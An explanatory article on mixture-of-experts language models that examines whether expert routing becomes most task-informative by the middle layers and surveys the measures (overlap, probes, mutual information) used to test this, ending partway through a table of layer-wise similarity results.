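# Whether expert routing in sparse language models settles by the middle layers, and where the task is worked out

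## What does a router choose, and what would it mean for its choices to settle?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer in which many parallel subnetworks, called experts, replace some or all of the feed-forward blocks. At each MoE layer, a small component called the router scores the experts and selects the few that will process each token. The model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. In Mixtral 8x7B, described in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), each token has access to 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion. The design is now common. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the top ten models with disclosed architectures in the rankings of the testing site Artificial Analysis were all MoE models.

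Anyone who can run a sparse language model can record which experts process each token at each layer. Some researchers who studied such records found that expert selections are most informative about the task in the middle layers, and that later layers add little. One interpretation is that the late layers carry out a task already chosen. Whether this holds depends on what a router does and on how the loose terms "settle" and "task" are defined.

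### From a token to a set of experts

A transformer cuts text into tokens, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector for a token is its residual stream, and the value of that vector at a given layer is the hidden state. Every layer adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network (FFN) works on each token separately. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the layer as

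$$H = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad Y = H + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(H)),$$

where X holds the hidden states coming in, Y those going out, and LN is a normalisation step. Because a layer adds to the stream and does not overwrite it, something written early can still be there for a much later layer to use. This view of the transformer goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Talking Heads* later traced a case of it in two language models, where early layers pass features to later ones through small subspaces of the stream.

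An MoE layer changes only the FFN. Let h be the normalised hidden state of one token. The router is a matrix W with one row per expert, and the layer computes

$$z = Wh, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z), \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } p,$$

$$g_e = \frac{p_e}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} g_e\, E_e(h) + \sum_{j} E^{\text{shared}}_j(h).$$

The numbers in z are the router logits. Softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to one. The k experts with the largest shares form the expert selection S, and the layer rescales their shares to add up to one again. The output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026), whose notation this follows, leaves shared experts out of its routing analysis for that reason,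 so even a complete routing trace is only a partial record of the computation.

Take a hidden state with two components, h = (1, 2), four experts and k = 2.

| Expert | Row of W | Logit | Softmax share | Weight after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.087 | not used |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.032 | not used |

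The router selects experts 1 and 3. Suppose expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 3 returns (0, 2). The layer's output is then 0.731 × (1, 0) + 0.269 × (0, 2) = (0.731, 0.538), and the residual stream moves from (1, 2) to (1.731, 2.538) if we ignore normalisation. Mixtral first picks the top two logits and then applies softmax to those alone, which gives the same weights because the common denominator cancels. Other models use a sigmoid instead of the softmax.

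A second token with h = (2, 4) has logits 4, 0, 2 and −2. It goes to the same two experts, now with weights 0.881 and 0.119. The selection is therefore a coarser record than the logits, and the logits are themselves coarser than the hidden state wherever there are fewer experts than dimensions. What survives also has to be linearly accessible, as *RouterInterp* (2026) points out: a router is a linear map, so nothing that a linear map cannot extract from h can affect the choice. (This is also what allows researchers to split a hidden state into a part the router can read and a part it cannot.)

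Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that a selection stays the same as long as every logit moves by less than half the gap between the lowest-scoring expert selected and the highest-scoring expert left out. In the example, that gap is 1, between experts 3 and 2, so shifts below 0.5 don't change the selection. For a token with a gap of 0.01, numerical noise could change which experts are selected.

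Real models have many more possible selections than this. The sizes below come from Jiang and colleagues for Mixtral and from *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) for the other four. The last column is a combinatorial calculation.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Possible selections at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 28 |
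| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 35,960 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | about 75 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | about 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | about 1.4 trillion |

Each selection of experts in a Mixtral layer can carry at most 4.8 bits of information about any label, compared with about 40 bits in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A weak link between routing and topic is therefore not quite the same finding in the two models.

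Depth matters to routing because the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Near the input it mostly reflects the token itself, and by later layers attention has mixed in information from the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday passage and a coding passage and recorded which experts GPT-OSS-20B used for it in each. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones.

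### The same grouping under other numbers

It is tempting to say that routing has settled when a token keeps going to the same expert. That cannot be the meaning. Each layer has its own router and its own experts, trained as separate weights, and "expert 2" at layer 10 has nothing in common with "expert 2" at layer 20 except the digit. Imagine a model with four experts per layer and k = 2 that receives three kinds of prompt:

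| Prompt | Experts at layer 10 | Experts at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Mathematics | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Story | 3, 4 | 2, 4 |

The pattern is the same in each layer. Code and mathematics share one expert, mathematics and story share one, and code and story share none, so the selected experts identify the kind of prompt with certainty. When the layers are compared by expert number, using Jaccard similarity (the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union), code scores 1/3, mathematics 0 and story 1/3, for a mean of 0.22. Two random pairs out of four experts would average 0.39. By this measure routing looks thoroughly reshuffled between layers, although it sorts the prompts in the same way.

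Something like this happens in real models. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that rank near the top whatever the subject of the question. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite they found experts 7, 13, 22 and 42 at layer 3, experts 28, 43 and 54 at layer 11, and experts 4, 14, 47 and 61 at layer 19. No number recurs, but at all three depths a few generalists take most of the traffic. Their high Jaccard scores compare subjects within a layer, not one layer with the next. Ye and colleagues met the same problem when they drew token paths through Qwen3-30B-A3B, and had to reorder the experts at each layer to make the picture legible.

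### Four claims that "settles early" can make

Once "same expert" is out of the way, at least four claims remain, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

- *Information plateau*: after some depth, expert selections say no more about a given label than they did before. How to measure this is a subject of its own.
- *Stable grouping*: inputs that share experts at one depth go on sharing experts further up, whatever the numbers of those experts.
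- *Predictability*: from the state at an early layer one can tell which experts later layers will select.
- *Commitment*: after some depth, changing the selections or the hidden state no longer alters which task the model performs.

Grouping can change even when the curve plateaus. Suppose the three kinds of prompt are equally common, and layer 10 sends code and mathematics to one set of experts and stories to another, while layer 20 separates code from the other two. Both layers carry 0.92 bits about the kind of prompt. Grouping also changes differently across models. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, compared which experts different subject domains use at the first, middle and last layers. In Qwen3-235B-Thinking, expert use in most domains diverged by the middle layer and converged again by the last, while in DeepSeek-R1 it kept diverging through the last layer.

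Predictability is the hardest of the four to define. When a model runs deterministically, the hidden states of all tokens at one layer determine everything that happens to those tokens in later layers, so the rest of the network is always a successful predictor. A claim of predictability is therefore informative only if the study specifies what the predictor may see and how simple it must be. Even then, the later layers still have to carry out the computation being predicted. Labzin and colleagues also found that the parts of the hidden state that are easiest to forecast from layer to layer are not the parts that best recover the router's choices.

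Commitment is a causal claim, so establishing it requires an intervention as well as routing traces. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, blocked experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that serve almost only one language. In their case study, blocking the Chinese-language experts in late layers made the model mix languages in its answer. If the output language counts as the task, intervening in late layers could still disrupt it.

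A late change in routing doesn't always change the task. Yoon and colleagues replaced the selection of experts at the last MoE layer with alternatives of equal size and found that, on hard tokens, some alternatives gave the correct next token a much higher probability, though the model was still solving the same mathematics problem. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) notes that a changed selection may even leave the emitted token the same. In small transformers without experts, by contrast, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes early commitments, for instance to a rhyme, that no later layer corrects.

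Routing can also settle in two ways unrelated to depth, one of which happens during training. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on the open model of that name, defines router saturation as the share of a token's k experts that are the same in a saved copy of the partly trained model and in the finished one, averaged over all tokens. With k = 8, a token that already goes to six of its eight final experts counts as 75%. Expert numbers can be compared here because they refer to the same layer at different points in training. Saturation reached up to about 60% after 1% of pretraining and up to about 80% after 40%, against 12.5% for random routing. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports over 70% in most layers by the midpoint of training. OLMoE's later layers saturated earlier in training than its first layer did, but this doesn't show whether a token's routing settles as it passes through the layers.

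The other kind of settling is from one token to the next in the text. Jiang and colleagues counted how often two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert in Mixtral. This happened about 14% of the time at layer 0, close to the 12.5% expected by chance, but 24 to 28% of the time at layer 15 and 20 to 26% at layer 31.

### What studies call the task

"Task" is also poorly defined. *OpenMoE* (2024) treated domain, language, task and token as separate ways of sorting inputs, and later work has added more.

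Many labels apply to a whole prompt or document. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) used 80 prompts in four categories: code, mathematics, stories and factual questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam benchmark into nine domains. *OLMoE* and Jiang and colleagues labelled text by its source, such as GitHub or scientific papers, and Chen, Cai and colleagues labelled it by language. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) labelled prompts as benign or harmful, and *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) contrasts experts for mathematics with experts for images.

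Other labels change from word to word. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the experts chosen for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "the central bank", and the two sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 14.3% at the first routing step. Ye and colleagues did something similar with the colon, which can introduce a list, separate hours from minutes or mark a type in Python. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng instead label sentences or clauses of the model's working with six reasoning behaviours: planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection and conclusion.

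Routing can also be compared with labels for an entire attempt at a problem, such as its final answer or whether it is correct. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, held the emitted token constant and found that the selected experts still differed by problem and by the model's reasoning-effort setting. Around the point where the model begins its answer, attempts with similar routing also tended to share a final answer. *Beyond the Trace* (2026) tried to predict an attempt's final answer from routing and did no better than chance (0.493), though routing did help to predict whether the attempt would be correct. The two results need not conflict, because Chen, Yu and colleagues measured routing when the model was already beginning to write its answer.

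These labels are not interchangeable. Brackets and indentation reveal code in the first layer, before any context has come in, but no single token shows whether a sentence is a new deduction or a repetition. Different labels can even produce opposite patterns across layers. Chen, Cai and colleagues found the routing of different languages most alike in the middle layers, while *Seeing but Not Thinking* found most of its mathematics experts there. Within one model, routing could therefore be most specific to the task in the middle layers when tasks are defined by subject matter, but not when they are defined by language.

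### What depends on the answer

For people who want to understand these models, routing is attractive because it is discrete and easy to record. Avinash hopes that, if different tasks regularly use different experts, the traces will offer a manageable view of how a model organises its work. Monitoring is the more practical use. *Beyond the Trace* proposes routing as a running check on the quality of a reasoning process, and Chen, Yu and colleagues use it to pick one answer out of 64 attempts without comparing the answers' text. An information plateau would be enough for these uses, because if the late layers add nothing about the label, a monitor can read a few middle layers and ignore the rest.

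Steering requires more than being able to read the label from the routing. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng raise or lower the scores of chosen experts while the model runs, to stop it from re-checking solutions it has already found. Which layers such an edit can work in depends on commitment, meaning the point after which the task can no longer be changed. If the model reaches that point by the middle layers, an edit above them comes too late, even if the late routing still shows the label clearly. If the task can still be changed after the middle layers, a flat information curve is no reason to avoid editing the late layers.

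## How is the information in expert selections measured at each layer?

To draw an information curve, researchers must reduce the routing trace at each layer to a single number. They can compare prompts or tokens by the experts they share, train a classifier to predict a label from the routing, or count selections and calculate the information in bits. These methods can give different results for the same model, and both counting and pooling can produce a false plateau.

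### Overlap between prompts and between tokens

Avinash summarises each prompt as a routing signature, which records how often the prompt's tokens went to each expert. Suppose layer ℓ has E experts, and expert e processed tokens of prompt x a total of nₑ times. The signature's entry for that expert is

$$[s_\ell(x)]_e = \frac{n_e}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_E}.$$

The entries at each layer add up to one. For OLMoE-1B-7B, with 16 layers of 64 experts, a signature has 1,024 entries. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their signatures at each layer, averaged over the L layers:

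$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{s_\ell(x)\cdot s_\ell(y)}{\lVert s_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert s_\ell(y)\rVert}.$$

For a curve across depth, one skips the averaging and keeps the 16 cosines apart. Some pairs of prompts come from the same category and others from different categories. Cohen's d expresses the gap between the two mean similarities in units of their pooled standard deviation:

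$$d = \frac{m_{\text{within}} - m_{\text{across}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Avinash's 80 prompts form 760 pairs within a category and 2,400 across categories. Averaged over all layers, mean similarity was 0.8435 for pairs within a category (standard deviation 0.0879) and 0.6225 for pairs across categories (standard deviation 0.1687). Weighting the two variances by the number of pairs gives a pooled standard deviation of 0.153, so d = 0.221 / 0.153 = 1.44. A deeper layer can have a higher d because the gap between the two means is wider, or only because the similarities vary less. Because all 3,160 pairs come from the same 80 prompts, they provide much less evidence than 3,160 independent comparisons would.

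Even random routing can produce a cosine of 0.8. If every token goes to k of E experts at random, the cosine between two signatures, each taken over N tokens, is roughly N / (N + E/k − 1). For OLMoE this is N / (N + 7), or 0.82 for 32 tokens and 0.98 for 320. The measure therefore depends on prompt length even though the signature is normalised, and a raw cosine means little without a baseline computed for prompts of the same length.

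The usual measure for single tokens is the Jaccard similarity of two sets of experts selected at the same layer, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) used it in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* on 851 programs that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote in answer to one prompt. That model selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average out of a union of almost 16, and the similarity expected by chance is about 0.016. The chance level is about 0.07 for 8 of 64 experts and 0.18 for Mixtral's 2 of 8, so raw overlaps from different models are not comparable.

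Overlap also depends heavily on whether the two tokens are the same. Hayashi and colleagues aligned programs that compile to identical assembly code, then separated the positions where both programs had the same token from those where the tokens differed. Mean overlap was 0.65 for the same token and 0.18 for different ones. Pairs of different tokens are far more common, so an average over all pairs nearly matches the curve for different tokens and hides the curve for identical ones.

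### Reading a label with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from an internal signal. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng fitted one at each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took a token's 128 router logits, subtracted their mean, and used logistic regression to predict which of six reasoning behaviours the token's sentence or clause expressed. To test transfer between datasets, they gave a probe only coarser data on how often each expert was selected within a segment at four layers.

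They score their probes by macro-F1. For one behaviour, precision P is the share of the probe's positive calls that are right, and recall R is the share of true cases it finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the six behaviours, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one. A classifier that always predicts the most frequent behaviour scores 0.096. Five of its six F1 values are zero, so the sixth must be about 0.58, which corresponds to a behaviour that covers some 40% of the tokens. Plain accuracy would credit this useless classifier with 40%.

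Avinash trained a logistic regression on whole signatures and reported 92.5% accuracy on the four categories, with a spread of 6.1 points over five folds. Each fold tests 16 prompts, so one prompt changes a fold's accuracy by 6.25 points. A linear classifier can fit almost any labels with 64 training prompts in 1,024 dimensions, so only accuracy on the held-out prompts is informative. At this sample size, a difference of a few points between two layers would correspond to two or three prompts.

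### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how varied the selections at a layer are. If p(S) is the share of tokens that go to expert set S, the entropy in bits is

$$H = \sum_{S} p(S)\log_2\frac{1}{p(S)} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{S} p(S)\,\frac{1}{p(S)} = \log_2 M,$$

where M is the number of sets that occur. The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so the mean of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the mean. A router that selects k of n experts has at most C(n, k) possible sets, and the ceiling is therefore log₂ C(n, k). It reaches this ceiling only if it uses every set equally often.

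GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32 experts at each of 24 layers:

$$\binom{32}{4} = \frac{32\cdot 31\cdot 30\cdot 29}{4\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 1} = 35{,}960, \qquad \log_2 35{,}960 \approx 15.1, \qquad 24 \times 15.13 \approx 363.$$

So one token's routing trace can hold no more than 363 bits. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) estimates the entropy at each layer by counting selections on web text. The 24 estimates add up to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer. This sum is also an upper bound, because it equals the entropy of the whole trace only if the layers choose experts independently. If every layer grouped the tokens the same way and only the expert numbers differed, the sum would count the same information 24 times.

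These bits also do not measure information about the task specifically. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 entries, so a token's identity can account for at most 17.6 bits. Any other information in the trace must reflect context, and much of it may be unrelated to any label a researcher cares about.

Mutual information measures the part of the entropy that concerns a label Y:

$$I(S;Y) = \sum_{s,y} p(s,y)\log_2\frac{p(s,y)}{p(s)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y\mid S).$$

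The mutual information between the expert selection and the label Y is the number of bits by which knowing the selection reduces uncertainty about the label. It cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(Y), so with four equally common categories the maximum is 2 bits, whatever the size of the router. Replacing Y with the selection at another layer gives the mutual information between layers, which Nuriyev and Kulp also computed.

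Studies define S differently. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained a small English–German model with eight experts in each of four MoE layers for *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They took the router's softmax shares for all eight experts, before the top three were selected, and averaged them over the tokens of each linguistic category, so S is a single expert drawn from these shares. They also compared pairs of categories using the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of a divergence that measures how far two distributions lie from their average. When two labels are equally common, that divergence equals the mutual information. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) also takes S to be one selected expert at a time, and divides the mutual information by the entropy of the domain label. A score of 0 means all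 domains use the experts in the same proportions, and 1 means the selected expert identifies the domain.

Mutual information with single experts, average routing signatures and linear probes can all miss information that lies in the combination of experts selected. Suppose code tokens go to experts {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and story tokens to {1, 3} or {2, 4}, each half the time. Every expert then processes half of the code tokens and half of the story tokens, so the mutual information between any single expert and the kind of text is zero, although the pair identifies the kind of text with certainty. The average routing signatures are also identical, and no linear probe on these selections can separate the two kinds.

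### Why counting overstates information

Measuring whole sets avoids that problem, but a small sample misses rare selections and so makes the routing look less varied than it is. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives that, with K possible outcomes and N observations, the counting estimate of entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits.

Limited data tends to make entropy estimates too low but mutual information estimates too high. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains why, using recordings of responses to stimuli. Mutual information is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within each condition. The entropy within each condition is estimated from fewer observations, so it is underestimated by more, and subtracting it makes the result too high. With r possible selections, s labels and n observations,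 the estimate is too high by about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats, according to *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026), which proposes subtracting that amount.

The correction is small enough to use when measuring one expert at a time. With OLMoE's 64 experts, four labels and 1,000 tokens, it is 63 × 3 / 2,000 = 0.095 nats, or 0.14 bits out of a maximum of 2. For whole sets of experts in GPT-OSS-20B, the same formula gives 78 bits, far above the 2-bit maximum, so it no longer applies. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that entropy estimated from counts converges on the true value only if observations far outnumber possible outcomes.

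Suppose we take 100 tokens, 50 from each of two tasks, and no two tokens go to the same set of experts. Each observed pair of set and label then has a share of 1/100, as does each set, and each label has a share of 1/2. The logarithm in every term of the sum is log₂ 2, so the estimate is exactly 1 bit, the maximum. Random routing would give the same result if no set were repeated. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes this saturation for patterns of active neurons in ordinary networks and reports that standard bias corrections do not fix it. The paper gives two warning figures with each estimate: the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of observations, and the share of patterns that occur only once. Both are just as easy to compute for expert selections.

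This matters when comparing layers because routing may be more varied at some depths than at others. If individual selections become rarer with depth, a counting estimate can rise to H(Y) and stay there, producing a plateau that reflects only sample size. Estimates for pairs of layers are even harder because GPT-OSS-20B has 35,960² possible pairs of selections, about 1.3 billion, while Nuriyev and Kulp collected 100 million tokens. They use their between-layer values mainly for qualitative comparison.

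Shuffling the labels gives a direct estimate of the bias. Gopinath and colleagues shuffled them by sentence 1,000 times and found mean values of 0.0001 to 0.0004 at the four layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for the true labels. With 12,000 examples and only eight experts, bias is not a concern in their study. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies the same reasoning to individual experts. An expert that processes few tokens will look specialised by accident, so the score accounts for the divergence expected if the expert had drawn the same number of tokens at random from its layer.

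### How pooling can create a false plateau

When a label belongs to a whole prompt, it is natural to combine the evidence from all the prompt's tokens before scoring a layer. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks and two groups of experts. At one layer, the router sends a token to the group that matches its task 90% of the time, and at a later layer only 75% of the time. An observer who knows a token's group but not its task gains

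$$1 - h(0.9) = 0.53 \text{ bits}, \qquad 1 - h(0.75) = 0.19 \text{ bits},$$

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). Almost two thirds of the information per token has gone by the later layer. Now let the observer take a majority vote over several independent tokens from the same prompt:

| Tokens in the vote | Accuracy, 90% layer | Accuracy, 75% layer | Bits, 90% layer | Bits, 75% layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
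| 1 | 90% | 75% | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 89.6% | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 25 | above 99.99% | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With 25 tokens, accuracy exceeds 99% at both layers and the curve looks flat. The pooled vote shows whether the prompt's task can still be recovered from the routing, but not how strongly each routing decision depends on the task, so it can hide a large difference between layers. Measuring bits instead of accuracy doesn't help if the researcher computes the bits after pooling.

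The effect is weaker for real tokens because they are not independent. In Wang, Fayyaz and Peng's data, a majority vote over the token predictions in a segment scored 0.608, no better than the macro-F1 for single tokens. Neighbouring tokens probably tend to produce the same mistakes. Averaging the router logits over the segment before classifying it raised the score to 0.708. Pooling also reduced the gain from reading nine layers instead of one, from 5.1 points on single tokens to 2.3 on whole segments. A study that reports a plateau for whole prompts should therefore also show the curve for single tokens, or for short samples of equal length.

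### What the controls exclude

Some controls test whether routing could be associated with the task without being sensitive to it. Avinash randomly permutes the experts within each layer, which keeps routing equally sparse but destroys the pattern of which prompts share experts. Similarity above this baseline cannot come from sparsity alone. It could still come from a few experts that are selected for every prompt, so comparing similarity within and across categories is still needed. A second baseline simulates balanced routing by selecting experts uniformly at random, with the same total number of activations per layer. Its similarity fell between that of prompt pairs from different categories and that of pairs from the same category. Load balancing, which training usually encourages, therefore does not explain why the categories separate.

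An untrained router is a more demanding comparison than random routing. Gopinath and colleagues froze a router at its initial weights and measured an association of 0.027 at the layer where the trained router reached 0.115. Random routing gave about 0.002. Roughly a quarter of the association therefore appeared before the router had learned anything, presumably because even an arbitrary linear map picks up some of the differences between hidden states.

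Even with these controls, the classifier could be relying on the prompt's words. Avinash points out that it has access only to routing, but Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder that recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages from GPT-OSS-20B's expert selections alone. Code has its own vocabulary, so a classifier might identify a code prompt by the experts selected for brackets. To check for such shortcuts, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng trained readouts on the text itself, with the same neighbouring context. Word frequencies scored 0.566 and input embeddings 0.624, compared with 0.709 for the router. Position in the trace scored 0.124.

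A probe might also rely on phrases that open a sentence, such as "Wait" or "Let me". To test this, the same researchers dropped the first five tokens of every segment that had at least six. The score fell only from 0.693 to 0.677, while the five opening tokens alone gave 0.626. These checks exclude shallow cues in the wording, but they cannot show that the label is absent from the text, since GPT-5.5 assigned every label by reading the text.

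Probes on different signals need the same number of features for a fair comparison. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers and a router has 128 logits, so a probe on the hidden state has far more features to use. A probe on several router layers, however, has the advantage of drawing on several depths. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng controlled for both differences by taking hidden states from the same nine layers as the router logits and compressing them to the same number of features, 1,152. The scores were 0.657 and 0.659, so neither width nor the number of layers accounts for the near-tie.

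Sentences from one solution share names, numbers and a subject. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, a probe could recognise the problem and use that to guess the behaviour. This is a realistic risk because Chen, Yu and colleagues found that selected experts differ by problem even when the emitted token is the same. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng therefore kept all sentences from a problem in the same set, with 219 problems for training, 49 for development and 62 for testing, and they resampled whole problems to compute confidence intervals.

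Researchers can also use the development set to choose the best layer. The highest of 48 noisy scores usually overestimates that layer's true score. If all layers were equally informative and their errors were independent, the best one would exceed the average by about 2.2 standard errors. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring layer and reports its score on the same data will therefore tend to find a decline on either side of it. Choosing the layer on development problems and scoring it on others removes this inflation.

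A study that tests many layers for a difference needs to correct for multiple tests. Chen, Yu and colleagues selected answers using one band of layers at a time, each a tenth of the network, and compared each result with that of the full network. In one setting, a single band differed at p = 0.045. Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of ten p-values by ten, raised that to 0.45. Cochran's Q, which tests whether the ten bands differ among themselves, gave p = 0.67. But a plateau is a claim that layers do not differ, and a non-significant test in a small sample cannot establish that. The claim also requires a bound on how large a difference the data could have missed.

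### What selection counts leave out

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to counting selections at all, because the analyst chooses the categories in advance and the labels are coarse compared with the division of labour one would expect among a hundred experts. A label for a whole document also covers tokens it doesn't fit, such as the story in a mathematics word problem. They also object that counts ignore router weights, so an expert with a small weight counts as much as any other even though it adds little to the layer's output.

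Their alternative starts from the output. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a vector as a combination of a few features out of a very large dictionary, on the MoE output of three layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Write g for an expert's router weight, u for its output, and w and b for the weights and bias with which the autoencoder detects one feature. For an active feature f, and with S the set of selected experts,

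$$f = \sum_{j \in S} g_j\,(w \cdot u_j) + b.$$

Each selected expert's share in a feature can be calculated directly by keeping only the positive terms. At layer 30, the three largest router weights averaged 0.231, 0.169 and 0.137, whereas the three largest shares in a feature averaged 0.512, 0.185 and 0.115. The smallest of the eight shares averaged 0.005, while the smallest weight averaged 0.074. Adding router weights to the counts would therefore correct only part of the error. Most selected experts may still be active, because each share refers to a single feature, and an expert that contributes almost nothing to one feature may dominate another.

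Chen, Yu and colleagues tested whether weights matter in practice. They compared ordinary Jaccard similarity with a weighted version,

$$J_w = \frac{\min(a_1,b_1) + \dots + \min(a_E,b_E)}{\max(a_1,b_1) + \dots + \max(a_E,b_E)},$$

where a and b hold the router weights of the two attempts, with zeros for experts not selected. They used both to choose one answer from many attempts at a problem. In 15,188 comparisons, the two versions picked different attempts only 5.4% of the time, and overall accuracy differed by 0.22 points (p = 0.25). The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one point. This is good evidence that selections alone suffice for that use, and some reason to expect the same for reading labels. It does not answer Zhuo and colleagues on what experts do, because router weights are not contributions.

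Expert selections also don't capture differences within an expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the neurons in each expert separately for each domain and found that the order varied between domains. Two tasks can therefore use different parts of the same expert, and computation can keep becoming more specific to the task after expert selections plateau.

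### Which method can test which claim

Testing for stable grouping requires comparing layers without matching their expert numbers. One way is to compute how similar the expert selections are for every pair of prompts at each of two layers, then correlate the two lists. The other meanings of "settle" require different measurements, and none of the methods here can test commitment without an intervention.

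| Method | Meaning of "settle" it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routing signatures with cosine similarity | Stable grouping, by correlating prompt similarities between layers | Ignores which experts a token uses together |
| Cohen's d on those similarities | Information plateau, loosely, as separation between categories | Mixes the size of the gap with the amount of scatter |
| Jaccard similarity of selected sets | Stable grouping of tokens, by the same correlation | Depends on token identity and on the chance level |
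| Linear probe for a label | Information plateau | Finds only what a linear map can read; pooling can flatten the curve |
| Linear probe for later selections | Predictability | Depends on what the probe receives as input |
| Entropy of selections | None; it caps how much a selection can reveal | Measures variety, whatever its cause |
| Mutual information with a label | Information plateau | Too high when many selections are rare |
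| Mutual information between layers | Predictability from earlier selections alone | Needs far more data, because it counts pairs of selections |

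## At which depth do expert selections say most about the task?

Studies disagree about the depth at which expert selections are most informative about the task. Most put the peak between about a quarter and about four fifths of the way through the model, but a few found it almost at the input or at the last layer. The question hardly arose in 2024, because the leading view was that expert selections follow the token and barely depend on its context. *OpenMoE*, the report on a family of open models with up to 34 billion parameters, reached that conclusion. These later studies found that context does affect routing and that its effect changes with depth.

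### Does routing follow the token or its context?

The OpenMoE team recorded which of 32 experts processed each token in text from different sources. The router sent books, web pages and code to nearly the same mix of experts, but its choices varied far more between individual tokens. It sent the word ending "ed" to only a few experts, whether it came from "preferred" or "led". One expert processed "can", "will" and "would", while another processed "have", "has" and "had". Tokens from mathematics and code went more often to expert 21, but so did equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both. An expert that seems to specialise in a task may therefore only specialise in tokens that are common in it.

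*OpenMoE* plots only the third MoE layer because the team saw no significant differences between layers. DeepSeek-MoE had the same pattern, but Mixtral did not. The paper suggests that Mixtral differs because its developers converted it from a trained model without experts, which had already learned higher-level meaning before they added a router.

Hayashi and colleagues tested the claim layer by layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 40-layer model. Their 851 programs were all responses to one request for a C function that sorts an array. The figures below are mean Jaccard similarities, with a chance level of 0.016. Programs are "equivalent" if they compile to identical assembly code.

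| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, other programs | Different tokens, other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
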